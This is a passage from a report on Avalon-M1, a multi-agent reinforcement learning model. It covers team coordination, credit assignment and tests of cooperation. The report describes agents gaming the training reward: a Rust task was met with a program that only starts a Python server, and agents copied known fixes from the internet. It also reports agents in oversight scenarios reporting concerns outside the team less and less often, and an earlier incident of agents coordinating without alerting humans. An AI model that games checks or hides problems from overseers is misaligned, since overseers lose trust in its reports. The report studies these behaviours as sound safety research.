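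Small teams earned the highest rewards when they spent 5% to 15% of their time coordinating, and larger teams when they spent 15% to 20%. Teams that hardly coordinated did worse than average, as did those that spent more than 40% of their time on it. Hard tasks may also cause heavy coordination, so these figures don't show that coordinating less would have helped the teams that did it most.

The amount of code grew slowly with team size, roughly as N^0.41, where N is the number of specialists. By that formula, eight specialists and their CEO write about 2.3 times as many lines as one specialist and a CEO. The exponent was 0.66 in open-ended tasks (a factor of 3.9) and 0.31 in tasks with a fixed specification (a factor of 1.9). Lines of code are a poor measure of value, and a team that has to reproduce a particular program may not need more of them.

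### What one training run can establish

Avalon-M1 shows that joint training with flat credit can produce working teams of up to nine agents, so unclear credit and instability don't always justify freezing the helpers. But Moonshot's swarm is much larger, and the two projects used different models, tasks and tools, so their results don't show which approach is better. A direct test would train two versions of the same starting model, one with helpers that learn and one with frozen helpers.

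No run used individual credit either. Flat credit was enough, but training with a counterfactual baseline or another estimate of each agent's contribution might have reached the same scores with fewer than 14,400 attempts per update. The small-model experiments on COSAC suggest that individual credit helps more as teams grow, but they don't show how well it would work on episodes that last hours.

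Jha and colleagues object that *Avalon-M1* doesn't show that teams do better than separate attempts by a model trained alone on a matched budget. This is a serious gap. About 90% of the training tokens came from teams, so both the single agent and the eight separate agents in the table were copies of a model that had mostly practised teamwork. A model trained only to work alone might have done better in both controls. General Reasoning acknowledges that it lacked the computing power to train such a model. s³ includes a solo learner of this kind, but only for a maze and a much smaller model.

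Jha and colleagues also point out that agents that can read each other's full logs may gain just because one of them sees everything. In s³, agents receive from teammates only what those teammates choose to send. Avalon-M1's readable logs make it harder to credit its scores to learned communication, though they don't undermine the scores themselves.

Training seemed to affect whether a model could use the organisation at all. Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA trained from the same base model as Avalon-M1, scored 2.7 points lower on average with an eight-hire team than alone in the same software, while Avalon-M1 scored 3.6 points higher. However, Nemotron had not been trained with this software, so part of the difference may be due to familiarity with the tools. During reinforcement learning, Avalon-M1's average score on the 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. That average covers the single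 agent and teams of three sizes, so the rise combines better teamwork with better individual work.

The training reward was sometimes misleading. Agents who had to write a database server in the programming language Rust submitted a Rust program that only started a Python server. In another environment, agents downloaded the original code or its fix from the internet in 24 of 66 attempts. These attempts averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. With flat credit, such a trick reinforces the whole team's behaviour. General Reasoning merged 305 fixes during the run, so the tasks changed. Scores on separate benchmarks are therefore better evidence of progress than the training reward.

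### Cooperation outside the training tasks

General Reasoning tested whether a team reward makes agents more cooperative in general. It used games and scenarios that weren't part of the training, usually with 30 runs for each saved version of the model.

In its stag hunt, eight agents choose between stag and hare. Choosing hare always gives a reward of 4, while choosing stag gives more, but only if at least six agents choose it. The share of agents choosing stag fell from 98% after 50 updates to 56% at the end, and the number of successful hunts in three rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47. More agents mentioned the safety of the guaranteed reward in their reasoning, but they didn't use more selfish language. Their caution resembles the relative overgeneralisation in the climbing game.

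Other games gave mixed results. When agents could contribute to a common fund, contributions started at roughly 50% of what they had, peaked at 81%, fell to 31% and ended at about 50%. When agents could also punish each other for giving too little, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%. Agents who shared a fishery never exhausted it. In a game between two groups, the share of tokens that agents spent on harming the other group fell from 56% to about 10%. Training seems to have made cooperation depend more on enforcement and reliable partners, without making the agents generally more selfish.

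The oversight scenarios are modelled on an incident in July 2026, when isolated agents coordinated over an improvised message board and none of them alerted a human. In the tests, none of Avalon-M1's agents took control from a human committee or joined a cyberattack, and at least 99% refused to sign a falsified safety report.

The agents became less likely to report problems to anyone outside the team. In the scenario about taking control, agents in every run reported a concern to an independent inspector at update 50, but from update 100 onwards this happened in at most 7% of runs. Reports about the cyberattack fell from 77% of runs to none. The share of agents who told the regulator about the falsified safety report fell from 68% to a low of 36%, then recovered to 53%, which was not statistically significantly different from the start. In their reasoning, agents mostly still recognised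 the problems, although by the end an agent considered raising the alarm in only 70% of the cyberattack runs.

General Reasoning suggests that agents stopped reporting because training never rewarded them for contacting anyone outside the team, but its experiments don't isolate this cause. There is no comparison with a model trained equally long on solo tasks, so the decline might also come from reinforcement learning in general. The company plans to try rewarding external reports in future runs, which would test its explanation more directly.
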